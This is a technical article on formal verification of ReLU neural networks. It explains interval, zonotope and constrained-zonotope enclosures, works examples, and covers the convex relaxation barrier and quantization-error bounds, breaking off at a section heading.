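# Constrained zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes for verifying ReLU neural networks

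## Verifying ReLU networks with sets: activation patterns and zonotopes

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a network meets a stated requirement on every input in some range. Testing cannot do this, because it covers finitely many inputs and even a narrow range of sensor readings contains infinitely many. Verifiers therefore propagate whole sets of inputs through the network, and what they can prove depends largely on how they represent those sets. The zonotope, a centrally symmetric polytope stored as one vector and one matrix, is among the least computationally demanding representations that still record how neurons depend on one another. Its two extensions, the constrained zonotope and the hybrid zonotope, are more precise but require more computation. A hybrid zonotope can exactly describe a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common artificial neurons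 in this literature.

### The verification problem

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, state the problem in a form familiar to most of the field. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, the task is either to prove that f(X), the reachable set of outputs, does not intersect U, or to produce a counterexample, an input x in X whose output f(x) lies in U.

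A standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes one of the ten usual requirements for these networks, which is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. X is the set of readings with distance at least 55,947.691, own speed at least 1145 and intruder speed at most 60, and U is the set of outputs whose clear-of-conflict score exceeds 1500. For image networks, nobody can write down a set such as all pictures of a pedestrian, so verifiers usually check local robustness instead. X is one image plus every variation of its pixels up to size ε, and U contains every output that changes the predicted class.

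A verifier is sound if every network it reports as safe is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the network is safe. Sound verifiers usually compute an enclosure, a set Y guaranteed to contain f(X), and check that Y does not intersect U. If Y does intersect U, the network may have an unsafe output, or Y may intersect U only because it is larger than f(X). PyRAT, the verifier that Lemesle and colleagues built at the French research body CEA, then returns "unknown". Completeness takes a lot of computation because the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. PyRAT achieves it by splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones, exponentially many in the worst case, and analysing each in turn.

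A method that is sound in exact arithmetic can lose soundness in floating-point arithmetic, because rounding can make the computed enclosure slightly too small. PyRAT prevents this on CPUs by rounding every operation outward, but on GPUs it gives up this guarantee for speed.

### Activation patterns

A neuron in a ReLU network forms a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, its pre-activation z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) defines the activation pattern of an input as the list of these states over all hidden neurons.

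The network is affine on any set of inputs that share an activation pattern. For a layer with weight matrix W and constant vector b, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The layer computes D(Wx + b) for every input with that pattern, because ReLU keeps the pre-activation of a neuron that is on and replaces that of a neuron that is off with zero. The next layer does the same with its own fixed matrix, vector and D. A composition of affine maps is affine, so f(x) = Cx + d for all inputs that share the pattern, where C and d depend only on the pattern.

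Those inputs form a convex polyhedron. Each neuron in the first layer contributes one linear inequality in x, either z > 0 or z ≤ 0. Once these states are fixed, the pre-activations of the second layer are also affine functions of x and contribute one inequality each. The same holds for each later layer. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) contains a proof for any depth, with one inequality per hidden neuron. Two neighbouring patterns can produce the same C and d, so a region on which the network is affine may be larger than the region of a single pattern.

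With N hidden neurons there are 2^N conceivable patterns, but far fewer occur because the neurons constrain one another. Vincent and Schwager cite N^n as a better empirical estimate, where n is the number of inputs. Their randomly initialised network with 2 inputs and 20 hidden neurons has 166 affine regions, compared with 400 from N^n and over a million from 2^N. Plain enumeration is still impractical for large networks, since Vincent and Schwager put the number of regions in a given input set at 10^5 to 10^6 for networks with only a few hundred neurons. Small changes to the weights rarely alter which patterns occur. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove this for networks without the constants b, for all weights outside a set of measure zero.

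Bounds on the pre-activations further reduce the number of possible patterns. Suppose a verifier has proved that z stays between l and u for every input in X. The neuron always outputs z if l ≥ 0 and always outputs 0 if u ≤ 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and its ReLU is a linear function on X. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable. If p neurons are unstable, at most 2^p patterns can occur over X. Stability depends on the quality of the bounds as well as on the network, because a neuron whose pre-activation never changes sign still counts as unstable if its bounds are too loose to show this.

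A network small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. It has one input x in [-1, 1], two hidden neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x + 1/2) - ReLU(x).

The pre-activations are z₁ = x + 1/2, which runs from -1/2 to 3/2, and z₂ = x, which runs from -1 to 1. Both neurons are unstable, yet only three of the four patterns occur:

- For x ≤ -1/2 both neurons are off and y = 0.
- For -1/2 < x ≤ 0 only the left-hand ReLU is on and y = x + 1/2.
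- For x > 0 both are on and y = (x + 1/2) - x = 1/2.

The missing pattern cannot occur because it requires both x > 0 and x + 1/2 ≤ 0. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1/2 and stays there, so the reachable set is exactly [0, 1/2].

### From intervals to zonotopes

The simplest enclosure keeps one interval for each neuron. ReLU is an increasing function, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In the two-neuron example, the ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1.5] and [0, 1]. Since y = h₁ - h₂, interval arithmetic gives y the range [0 - 1, 1.5 - 0] = [-1, 1.5], which is five times as wide as the true range. An output of 1.5 would require x = 1 in one neuron and x ≤ 0 in the other, but interval arithmetic cannot rule this out because it stores no link between the two neurons. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate the same problem with x - x, which interval arithmetic puts in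 [-2, 2] for x in [-1, 1].

A zonotope stores the link. It is the set

Z = { c + Gξ : every entry of ξ lies between -1 and 1 },

where the vector c is the centre, each column of the matrix G is a generator, and each entry of ξ is a factor. (Much of the literature writes ε for ξ and calls the factors noise symbols.) To picture the set, start at c and slide along each generator by any amount up to its full length, forwards or backwards. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has the example with centre (2, 3) and generators (1, 1) and (0, 1). Sliding along (1, 1) draws a slanted line segment, and sliding that segment along (0, 1) sweeps out a parallelogram. A box is the special case in which every generator points along a coordinate axis. Koller and colleagues offer another picture, in which a zonotope is the shadow that a higher-dimensional cube of factors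 casts under the map G.

Networks are mostly affine maps, which can be applied to zonotopes without error. Applying x → Wx + b to every point of Z gives the zonotope with centre Wc + b, generator matrix WG and the same factors.

Bounds are nearly as cheap. To find the largest value of a linear function a·z over Z, note that a·(c + Gξ) is a sum in which each factor appears once, multiplied by a number a·g, where g is its generator. Setting the factor to 1 when that number is positive and to -1 when it is negative makes every term as large as possible. The range of a·z is therefore

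a·c - Σ|a·g| to a·c + Σ|a·g|,

with the sum running over all generators. No optimisation solver is necessary. The same formula supplies the pre-activation bounds l and u at each layer, and the final safety check too. If U consists of the outputs with Ay ≤ b, it is enough to find one row of A for which the smallest value over the output zonotope already exceeds the matching entry of b.

The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, it is computed by adding the centres and placing the two generator matrices side by side, so each set keeps its own factors. This is correct for adding an independent error, but it can overestimate the range of the sum of two neurons that depend on the same input. With x = ξ₁, the Minkowski sum of the ranges of x and -x is [-2, 2], the same as with interval arithmetic. If x and -x are instead two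 coordinates of one zonotope, they share ξ₁, and adding them with an affine map gives ξ₁ - ξ₁ = 0.

Program analysts relied on this effect well before neural network verification existed. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) bounds the variables of numerical programs with expressions that share factors, because the sharing preserves the affine correlations between variables. Lemesle and colleagues give an example of using shared factors to answer a safety question. Suppose two outputs have the enclosures y₀ = 3ξ₁ + 2ξ₂ - 2 and y₁ = ξ₁ + 2ξ₂, and the requirement is y₀ ≤ y₁. Separately, the outputs range over [-7, 3] and [-3, 3], so these ranges alone don't prove the requirement. But the difference y₀ - y₁ is 2ξ₁ - 2, which never exceeds 0, so the requirement holds.

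### The plain zonotope rule for an unstable ReLU

Zonotopes can be propagated exactly through stable neurons but not through unstable ones, because the graph of ReLU bends at zero and a zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre. For an unstable neuron, we instead cover the graph between l and u with a parallelogram that has two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ.

How steep should it be? Take 0 ≤ λ ≤ u/(u-l) to begin with. The lower edge is then the line λz, which touches the graph at the bend, and the upper edge has to pass through the point (u, u), which makes it λz + u(1-λ). The area is (1-λ)u(u-l), and this shrinks as λ grows. For slopes above u/(u-l) the point (l, 0) becomes the obstacle. The upper edge is then λ(z-l), and the area, λ(-l)(u-l), grows with λ. The two cases meet at

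λ = u/(u-l),

which is therefore the slope of least area. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, derived the rule in this way for their verifier DeepZ. The vertical gap between the edges at this slope is -ul/(u-l). Half of that gap is the offset

μ = -ul/(2(u-l)),

and the output of the neuron becomes

h = λz + μ + μξ_new,

where ξ_new is a fresh factor in [-1, 1]. The term λz carries over all the old factors, scaled by λ, and so keeps the link to the input and to the other neurons. The fresh factor stands for the error at the bend.

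Choosing the parallelogram of least area is a convention, and any parallelogram that covers the graph is sound. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that shows how the choice affects the output range. Their network has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ - x₂). The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so that neuron is stable and needs no new factor. The difference x₁ - x₂ lies in [-1, 1]. They relax that neuron with slope 0.5, using 0.5 as both the offset and the coefficient of the new factor, and get the output range [0, 3]. The formula above gives μ = 0.25 and the range [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2].

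The textbook calls the least-area parallelogram and the interval enclosure incomparable. For l = -1 and u = 1, the parallelogram has area 1, half that of the interval's box, but it includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output.

Each unstable neuron adds one generator, so the analysis takes more computation as their number grows. Singh and colleagues tested robustness around the first 100 images of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, on networks trained for robustness with DiffAI. For a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. For one with 34,688 hidden neurons, the share fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3, while the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. Singh and colleagues attribute the longer run times at larger ε to the growing number of unstable neurons. The falling share is harder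 to interpret, because an incomplete verifier can fail either because the network is unsafe or because the enclosure is too loose, and the failure doesn't show which.

In the two-neuron example it is possible to separate the two. The input is the zonotope x = ξ₁, with centre 0 and one generator of length 1. For the neuron with z₁ = ξ₁ + 0.5, l = -0.5 and u = 1.5, so

λ = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and μ = (1.5 × 0.5)/(2 × 2) = 0.1875,

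h₁ = 0.75(ξ₁ + 0.5) + 0.1875 + 0.1875ξ₂ = 0.5625 + 0.75ξ₁ + 0.1875ξ₂.

For the neuron with z₂ = ξ₁, l = -1 and u = 1, so

λ = 1/2 = 0.5 and μ = (1 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 0.25,

h₂ = 0.5ξ₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ξ₃.

Subtracting term by term gives

y = h₁ - h₂ = 0.3125 + 0.25ξ₁ + 0.1875ξ₂ - 0.25ξ₃.

The absolute values of the three coefficients add up to 0.6875, so the enclosure is [0.3125 - 0.6875, 0.3125 + 0.6875] = [-0.375, 1]. Its width is 1.375, compared with 2.5 for intervals and 0.5 for the true range.

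All of the gain comes from the shared factor ξ₁, whose coefficients 0.75 and 0.5 partly cancel in the difference h₁ − h₂. The zonotope's bounds on the individual neurons are looser than the interval bounds, with h₁ ranging over [-0.375, 1.5] and h₂ over [-0.5, 1]. Without the shared factor, the difference would range over [-1.375, 2], which is wider than the interval result.

If the unsafe set is all outputs of at least 1.2, the zonotope proves safety but intervals do not. With a threshold of 0.75 the network is still safe, but the zonotope reaches up to 1, so the answer is "unknown". With a threshold of 0.4 the network is unsafe, and the shared factors help find a counterexample. The enclosure attains its maximum at ξ₁ = 1, which corresponds to the input x = 1. Koller and colleagues run the network on inputs found this way to look for counterexamples, and here x = 1 is one, since f(1) =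 0.5.

The slack in the middle case comes from values of h₁ and h₂ that the ReLUs cannot output at the given x. The enclosure reaches y = 1 at x = 1 by pairing the correct h₁ = 1.5 with h₂ = 0.5, but a ReLU never outputs less than its pre-activation, which is 1 here. It reaches y = -0.375 at x = -1 by letting h₁ equal -0.375, but a ReLU never outputs a negative value. Linear constraints on the factors can enforce h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, which tightens the enclosure. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) add these constraints for each unstable neuron. Removing all the slack requires binary variables.

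## Constrained zonotopes: tightening a ReLU enclosure with linear constraints

In a plain zonotope every factor moves freely between -1 and 1, and in the two-neuron example this freedom let h₁ and h₂ take values that no ReLU can output. A constrained zonotope restricts the factors with linear equations. It is the set

Z = { c + Gξ : Aξ = b, every entry of ξ lies between -1 and 1 },

where c, G and ξ mean what they did before and each row of A, with the matching entry of b, is one equation. Scott and co-authors introduced it in 2016 as a tool for state estimation and fault detection. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, restate its main properties and apply it to ReLU networks that act as controllers. Two numbers give the size of a constrained zonotope: n_g, the number of generators, and n_c, the number of equations. If n_c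 is zero, the set is a plain zonotope.

A small example shows what an equation can do. Take the square of points (ξ₁, ξ₂), add a third factor whose generator is zero, and require

ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = -1.

The third factor does not affect the point's position, but ξ₃ = -1 - ξ₁ - ξ₂ must lie between -1 and 1, so ξ₁ + ξ₂ cannot exceed 0. The equation therefore removes the upper right half of the square and leaves the triangle with corners (-1, -1), (1, -1) and (-1, 1). A plain zonotope cannot be a triangle because it is always symmetric about its centre.

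### Operations and the link to polytopes

Let W be a second constrained zonotope, with centre c′, generator matrix G′, factors ξ′ and equations A′ξ′ = b′. All factors below lie between -1 and 1.

An affine map z → Rz + t changes the centre and the generators and leaves the equations alone:

RZ + t = { Rc + t + RGξ : Aξ = b }.

The Minkowski sum places the generators side by side, as for plain zonotopes, and keeps both systems of equations:

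Z ⊕ W = { c + c′ + Gξ + G′ξ′ : Aξ = b, A′ξ′ = b′ }.

Intersection is where the equations pay off. The intersection of two plain zonotopes is not a zonotope in general, so a verifier that uses them has to enclose it in a larger one, as *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) notes. For constrained zonotopes it is exact. The generalized intersection contains the points z of Z whose linear image Rz lies in W, and one more block of equations expresses this condition:

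Z ∩_R W = { c + Gξ : Aξ = b, A′ξ′ = b′, RGξ - G′ξ′ = c′ - Rc }.

Substituting z = c + Gξ and w = c′ + G′ξ′ into Rz = w gives the last block. The factors ξ′ have zero generators in the result, so they only ensure that a matching point of W exists. The result has as many generators and equations as the two sets combined, plus one equation for each row of R. When R is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary intersection.

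Cutting a set with a half-space h·z ≤ f takes a single extra factor. By the closed formula for plain zonotopes, h·z is never smaller than m = h·c - Σ|h·g|, where the sum runs over the generators g. After the cut h·z therefore lies between m and f, an interval of length d = f - m. A new factor ξ_s can sweep that interval:

h·z = f - d/2 - (d/2)ξ_s.

Substituting z = c + Gξ and collecting the factors on the left gives the equation to add:

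h·Gξ + (d/2)ξ_s = f - h·c - d/2.

For the square and the half-space ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≤ 0, m = -2 and d = 2, so the equation becomes ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = -1, as in the triangle example.

We can also use this formula to show that constrained zonotopes are exactly the bounded convex polytopes. Any bounded convex polytope fits inside a box, which is a zonotope with one generator per dimension. Cutting the box with each of the polytope's half-spaces in turn leaves the polytope, written as a constrained zonotope. For m half-spaces in n dimensions, this construction uses n + m generators and m equations. Conversely, the factors that satisfy Aξ = b form a flat slice through a cube. This slice is a bounded convex polytope, so its image under an affine map, the constrained zonotope, is one too.

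### Bounds and emptiness

With the equations added, the closed formula for bounds no longer gives the exact range. It sets each factor to 1 or -1 independently, and the resulting combination may violate Aξ = b. For the triangle, the formula gives a maximum of 2 for ξ₁ + ξ₂, although the true maximum is 0. Finding the exact maximum of a·z requires solving a linear program (LP): maximise a·(c + Gξ) subject to Aξ = b and -1 ≤ ξ ≤ 1. A second LP gives the minimum. The closed formula remains sound because ignoring the equations can only enlarge the set, so a verifier can fall back on it if an LP takes too long.

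A plain zonotope always contains its centre, but a constrained zonotope can be empty because its equations Aξ = b may have no solution inside the cube. Zhang and Xu give the emptiness test from the 2016 paper, which solves another LP to minimise the largest absolute entry of ξ subject to Aξ = b. The set is empty exactly when this minimum exceeds 1 or the equations have no solution. A verifier can use this test as its final safety check by intersecting the output enclosure with the unsafe set U and testing whether the result is empty.

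### The ReLU rule with two constraints

The plain rule for an unstable neuron sets h = λz + μ + μξ_new, with λ = u/(u-l) and μ = -λl/2. As ξ_new runs from -1 to 1, h covers the strip

λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z - l).

The constrained rule keeps this strip and adds two inequalities that every ReLU satisfies, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. They make the lower edge of the strip redundant. The slope λ lies between 0 and 1, so λz is below 0 when z is negative and below z when z is positive. That leaves three conditions:

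h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ λ(z - l).

They describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), known as the triangle relaxation. The graph of the ReLU consists of the two sides that meet at (0, 0), so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the whole triangle. The triangle is therefore the smallest convex enclosure for a single neuron with known bounds l and u. Its area is -lu/2, half that of the strip.

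Both new conditions are linear inequalities in the factors. Substituting the formula for h turns h ≥ 0 into λz + μ + μξ_new ≥ 0 and h ≥ z into (λ - 1)z + μ + μξ_new ≥ 0, where z is an affine expression in the older factors. PyRAT stores them in this form. Lemesle and colleagues define a constrained zonotope with inequalities instead of the equations used in the 2016 definition. Each unstable neuron adds one factor and two inequalities.

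The two forms describe the same sets. Suppose the inequality is a·ξ + β ≥ 0. Over the cube of factors, the left side is at most s = β + Σ|aⱼ|, so the inequality confines it to the interval from 0 to s. A slack factor ξ_s can sweep that interval:

a·ξ + β = (s/2)(1 + ξ_s).

This is the half-space formula applied to the factors. Each inequality adds one factor, with a zero generator, and one equation. In the original form, the two-constraint rule therefore adds three factors and two equations per unstable neuron. Zhang and Xu build the same triangle with four new factors and three equations. They represent h by a new factor alone, without the strip, so they must impose the upper edge as a third condition. With the strip, the limit ξ_new ≤ 1 already imposes that edge.

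Inequalities also suit the way PyRAT computes bounds. General-purpose solvers have trouble with the many constraints of a large network, and their floating-point results may be unsound. Lemesle and colleagues therefore use Lagrangian duality. To bound a quantity α·ξ + β from below, choose a multiplier τₖ ≥ 0 for each constraint Aₖ·ξ + bₖ ≥ 0, and subtract τₖ times its left side. At every permitted ξ the left side is non-negative, so the subtraction can only lower the value. What remains is an affine expression with no constraints attached, and the closed formula gives its minimum over the cube:

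β - Σₖ τₖbₖ - Σⱼ |αⱼ - Σₖ τₖAₖⱼ|.

Every choice of non-negative multipliers yields a valid lower bound, and the best choice gives the exact optimum of the LP. With all multipliers at zero, the formula reduces to the plain zonotope bound. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent, and stopping the search early gives a looser but still sound bound. The formula for an upper bound adds the multiples instead of subtracting them.

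### The two-neuron example with constraints

The plain zonotope gave

y = 0.3125 + 0.25ξ₁ + 0.1875ξ₂ - 0.25ξ₃,

with x = ξ₁ and the output range [-0.375, 1]. The constrained rule adds four inequalities:

- h₁ ≥ 0 becomes 0.5625 + 0.75ξ₁ + 0.1875ξ₂ ≥ 0.
- h₁ ≥ x + 1/2 becomes 0.0625 - 0.25ξ₁ + 0.1875ξ₂ ≥ 0.
- h₂ ≥ 0 becomes 0.25 + 0.5ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₃ ≥ 0.
- h₂ ≥ x becomes 0.25 - 0.5ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₃ ≥ 0.

With slack factors, the set has seven generators and four equations, compared with three generators and no equations for the plain zonotope.

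This LP is small enough to solve by hand. At a given x, y is largest when h₁ takes the largest value in its triangle, 0.75(x + 1), and h₂ takes the smallest in its own, max(0, x). This upper bound on y is 0 at x = -1, rises to 0.75 at x = 0 and falls to 0.5 at x = 1. The smallest y at a given x comes from h₁ = max(0, x + 1/2) and h₂ = 0.5(x + 1), and this lower bound reaches its minimum of -0.25 at x = -1/2. The constrained zonotope therefore gives the range [-0.25, 0.75]. Its width is 1, compared with 1.375 for the plain zonotope and 0.5 for the true range.

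Multipliers reach the same upper bound without a solver. Adding half of the constraint h₂ ≥ x to y gives

y ≤ 0.4375 + 0.1875ξ₂ - 0.125ξ₃,

in which ξ₁ has cancelled, and the right side is at most 0.4375 + 0.1875 + 0.125 = 0.75. A multiplier of 1/4 would have given 0.875, which is looser but still valid, and a multiplier of 0 gives back the plain bound of 1.

The tighter enclosure proves some safety properties that the plain zonotope cannot, but not all of them. If the unsafe set is all outputs of at least 0.8, the constrained zonotope proves safety and the plain one does not. If the threshold is 0.75, the constrained zonotope just touches the unsafe set, so the result is still "unknown", although the network never outputs more than 0.5.

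### What separate relaxation loses

All the remaining slack comes from the upper edges of the triangles, because their lower edges follow the ReLU exactly. At x = 0, the first triangle allows h₁ = 0.75, but the ReLU outputs 0.5. At x = -1/2, the second triangle allows h₂ = 0.25, but the ReLU outputs 0.

A tighter convex enclosure can remove this slack. The points (x, h₁, h₂) that the network produces form a bent line through (-1, 0, 0), (-1/2, 0, 0), (0, 1/2, 0) and (1, 3/2, 1), and their convex hull is the tetrahedron with these corners. At the corners, y = h₁ - h₂ is 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2. A linear function on a polytope takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so y ranges over exactly [0, 1/2] on the tetrahedron. A constrained zonotope can represent this tetrahedron, as it can any bounded convex polytope. The triangles supply only two of the tetrahedron's four faces, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₁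 ≥ x + 1/2. The other two, 2h₁ ≥ 3h₂ and 2h₁ - h₂ ≤ x + 1, each involve both neurons, so a rule that handles one neuron at a time cannot produce them.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied every method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex enclosure, including DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. For ReLU networks, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the LP that uses the triangle at every unstable neuron, with pre-activation bounds that come from LPs of the same kind. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that Lagrangian duality cannot overcome it, since even the dual of the original non-convex problem gives the same bound. A constrained zonotope built with the two-constraint rule describes the feasible set of this LP,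 so it is subject to the same barrier.

To find out how close existing methods were to the barrier, they solved the best triangle LP directly. This takes two LPs for each hidden neuron, to find its l and u, and then the final LPs for the output. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or under some perturbation of size up to ε. A verifier proves an upper bound on this error. For comparison, they also ran an exact method based on a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables may take only discrete values. It had a limit of one hour and gives a range where it ran out of time. The results below are for MNIST digits and networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

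| Training method and ε | Robust error from the exact method | Bound from the best triangle LP | Bound from a fast greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Trained with a convex relaxation, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The first row is the clearest because the exact method leaves little doubt about the true value. The best triangle LP certifies a robust error of about 10%, while the true error is below 6%. It improves on the greedy method but closes less than half of the gap. In the last row the gap is small because training pushed the network towards weights for which the relaxation is accurate. The barrier therefore matters most for networks that were not trained to be easy to verify.

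A second experiment measured the largest perturbation each method could certify as safe. On MNIST, for networks with normal or adversarial training, this certified size was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation that produced a successful attack. This evidence is weaker because it rests on ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may come from attacks that missed a smaller successful perturbation.

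Salman and colleagues list three possible sources of looseness. First, the relaxation treats a layer's pre-activations as if they filled a box, ignoring the dependencies between them. Second, loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later layers. Third, each unstable neuron adds some error. In the two-neuron example, l and u are exact, so the second source does not apply.

Later work got past the barrier in two ways. One is to give a single neuron a tighter relaxation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, over the box of the neuron's inputs. Take ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [-1, 1]. The pre-activation ranges from -2 to 2, so at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = -1, where the true output is 0, the triangle permits an output of 1. The tighter relaxation permits only 0 there, because the input is a corner of the box. On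 a standard set of benchmark networks, a fast algorithm that uses inequalities from this kind of relaxation proved more than the best triangle LP could. The tighter relaxation would not help in the two-neuron example, because each neuron there has a single input, and in that case the relaxation is the same as the triangle.

The other way is to relax several neurons together, as with the tetrahedron. Inequalities that link neurons are linear in the factors, so a constrained zonotope can store them like any others. Lemesle and colleagues name MN-BaB as a verifier that combines a multi-neuron relaxation with splitting into subproblems. The inequalities are hard to find because the joint hull of k unstable neurons has to cover up to 2^k activation patterns. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that computing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original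 verification problem. Even the tightest relaxation contains points that the network cannot produce. In the two-neuron example, the tetrahedron contains a point with x = 0 and y = 1/4, although f(0) = 1/2. Excluding such points requires either a separate set for each activation pattern or binary factors.

### An application to quantization error

Debbas and colleagues tested how much the two constraints help in practice with bounding quantization error, rather than with verifying robustness. A quantized network stores its weights and activations as low-bit integers, which saves memory and computation but changes the outputs. The quantization error is the difference between the outputs of the original and quantized networks, and the bound must hold over a whole region of inputs.

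In the quantized network, each hidden neuron rounds its pre-activation to the nearest integer and clamps the result to the range from 0 to a ceiling C. A verifier could enclose the rounding first and the clamping second, at the cost of two new factors. The joint rule of Debbas and colleagues covers both steps with one strip and one new factor. Its slope depends on where l and u lie relative to the two clamping thresholds. When the pre-activation crosses only the lower threshold, the slope is

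r/(r - l - 1/2),

where r is u rounded to the nearest integer. This resembles the slope u/(u-l) of the ReLU rule, with a correction for the rounding.

Suppose the pre-activation runs from -3 to 5 and C is 10. The joint rule has slope 5/7.5 = 2/3, and its new factor has coefficient 7/6, or about 1.17. In the two-step version, rounding adds an error of up to 1/2 and widens the range to [-3.5, 5.5]. The ReLU rule then has slope 5.5/9, which scales the rounding error down to about 0.31, and adds an error of about 1.07, for a total of 1.375. The joint rule is therefore tighter as well as smaller. Its constrained version adds two inequalities that keep the output between 0 and 5, the smallest and largest integers it can reach.

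The test used ten ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The input regions had radii of 3, 6, 13, 19 and 26, in units of 1/256, for a total of 150 runs. The baseline was QEBVerif's symbolic differential reachability analysis (DRA), an earlier method which tracks bounds on the error through the network. Debbas and colleagues computed l and u with the closed formula at every neuron and solved LPs only for the outputs. The table gives the average width of the error bounds and the average running time.

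| Radius | Width, plain zonotope | Width, constrained zonotope | Width, symbolic DRA | Time, constrained zonotope | Time, symbolic DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 94 ms | 422 ms |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 170 ms | 485 ms |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 413 ms | 611 ms |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 | 541 ms | 641 ms |
| 26 | 1108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 691 ms | 660 ms |

Debbas and colleagues report that constrained zonotopes improved on symbolic DRA by roughly 70–85% in width and 65–80% in running time at the two smallest radii. From radius 13 on, symbolic DRA gives tighter bounds, and at radius 26 it is also slightly faster. Plain zonotopes took about 2 ms on average, nearly 300 times faster than symbolic DRA and about 190 times faster than constrained zonotopes. The constraints made the bounds 36–39% narrower than those of plain zonotopes at every radius. Because this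 benefit is steady, something else must explain why symbolic DRA gives tighter bounds than constrained zonotopes at larger radii.

A likely cause is that the method propagates the two networks separately, with independent factors, and then subtracts the results, so the width of the error bound is the sum of the widths of the two output enclosures. Even a perfect quantization would leave a bound twice as wide as the output enclosure, which grows with the input region. The results at radius 19 fit this explanation. Finer quantization should shrink the error, and the bounds from symbolic DRA do shrink between 6 and 10 bits, but the zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3%. Sharing the input factors between the two networks made almost no difference. The average width for plain zonotopes was 361.18 with shared factors and 361.11 without, which suggests that most of the width comes from the factors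 that the activation rules add.

The advantage at small radii also varies with the number of bits. At radius 6, the constrained zonotope gives a width of 5.1 at 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for symbolic DRA, but at 10 bits symbolic DRA is tighter, at 2.8 compared with 3.7. All 150 runs use regions around the same input point, so the radius at which the tighter method changes could well be different for other inputs. The comparison also omits the second stage of QEBVerif, which refines its bounds with a MILP but takes much longer to run.

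Debbas and colleagues also compared two rules in a test that bears on the barrier. Their light rule uses two inequalities per quantized neuron, while their complete rule uses up to four and produces the convex hull of the round-and-clamp graph, which is the tightest possible convex relaxation of a single quantized neuron. The complete rule narrowed the bounds by less than 0.6%, for example from 4.66 to 4.65 at radius 6, and the light rule ran 35–46% faster.

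## Exact analysis with one constrained zonotope per activation pattern

Exact analysis without binary factors uses one constrained zonotope for each activation pattern. The network is affine on the inputs that share a pattern, so a constrained zonotope can represent their outputs exactly. The reachable set is the union of these constrained zonotopes, and the main difficulty is that there can be very many of them.

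### Splitting at an unstable neuron

Zhang and Xu build the list layer by layer. They apply the layer's affine map to each constrained zonotope in the list and compute the range [l, u] of every pre-activation. What happens at neuron i depends on this range:

- If l ≥ 0, the set stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, the ith coordinate becomes zero, which means replacing the ith entry of the centre and the ith row of the generator matrix with zeros.
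- If l < 0 < u, the algorithm cuts the set with the half-spaces zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≤ 0. It sets the ith coordinate to zero on the negative piece and carries both pieces on.

Affine maps and half-space cuts are both exact for constrained zonotopes, so no step introduces error. The two pieces overlap where zᵢ = 0, but this is harmless because the neuron outputs 0 there in either case. After k cuts, a piece has k more factors and k more equations than the input set.

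Every piece keeps the factors of the input set, so its equations also describe the inputs that lead to it. The network is safe exactly when no piece intersects the unsafe set U, and checking this takes one emptiness LP per piece. If a piece intersects U, adding the inequalities of U to the piece's equations gives all the unsafe inputs with that activation pattern.

### The splits in the two-neuron example

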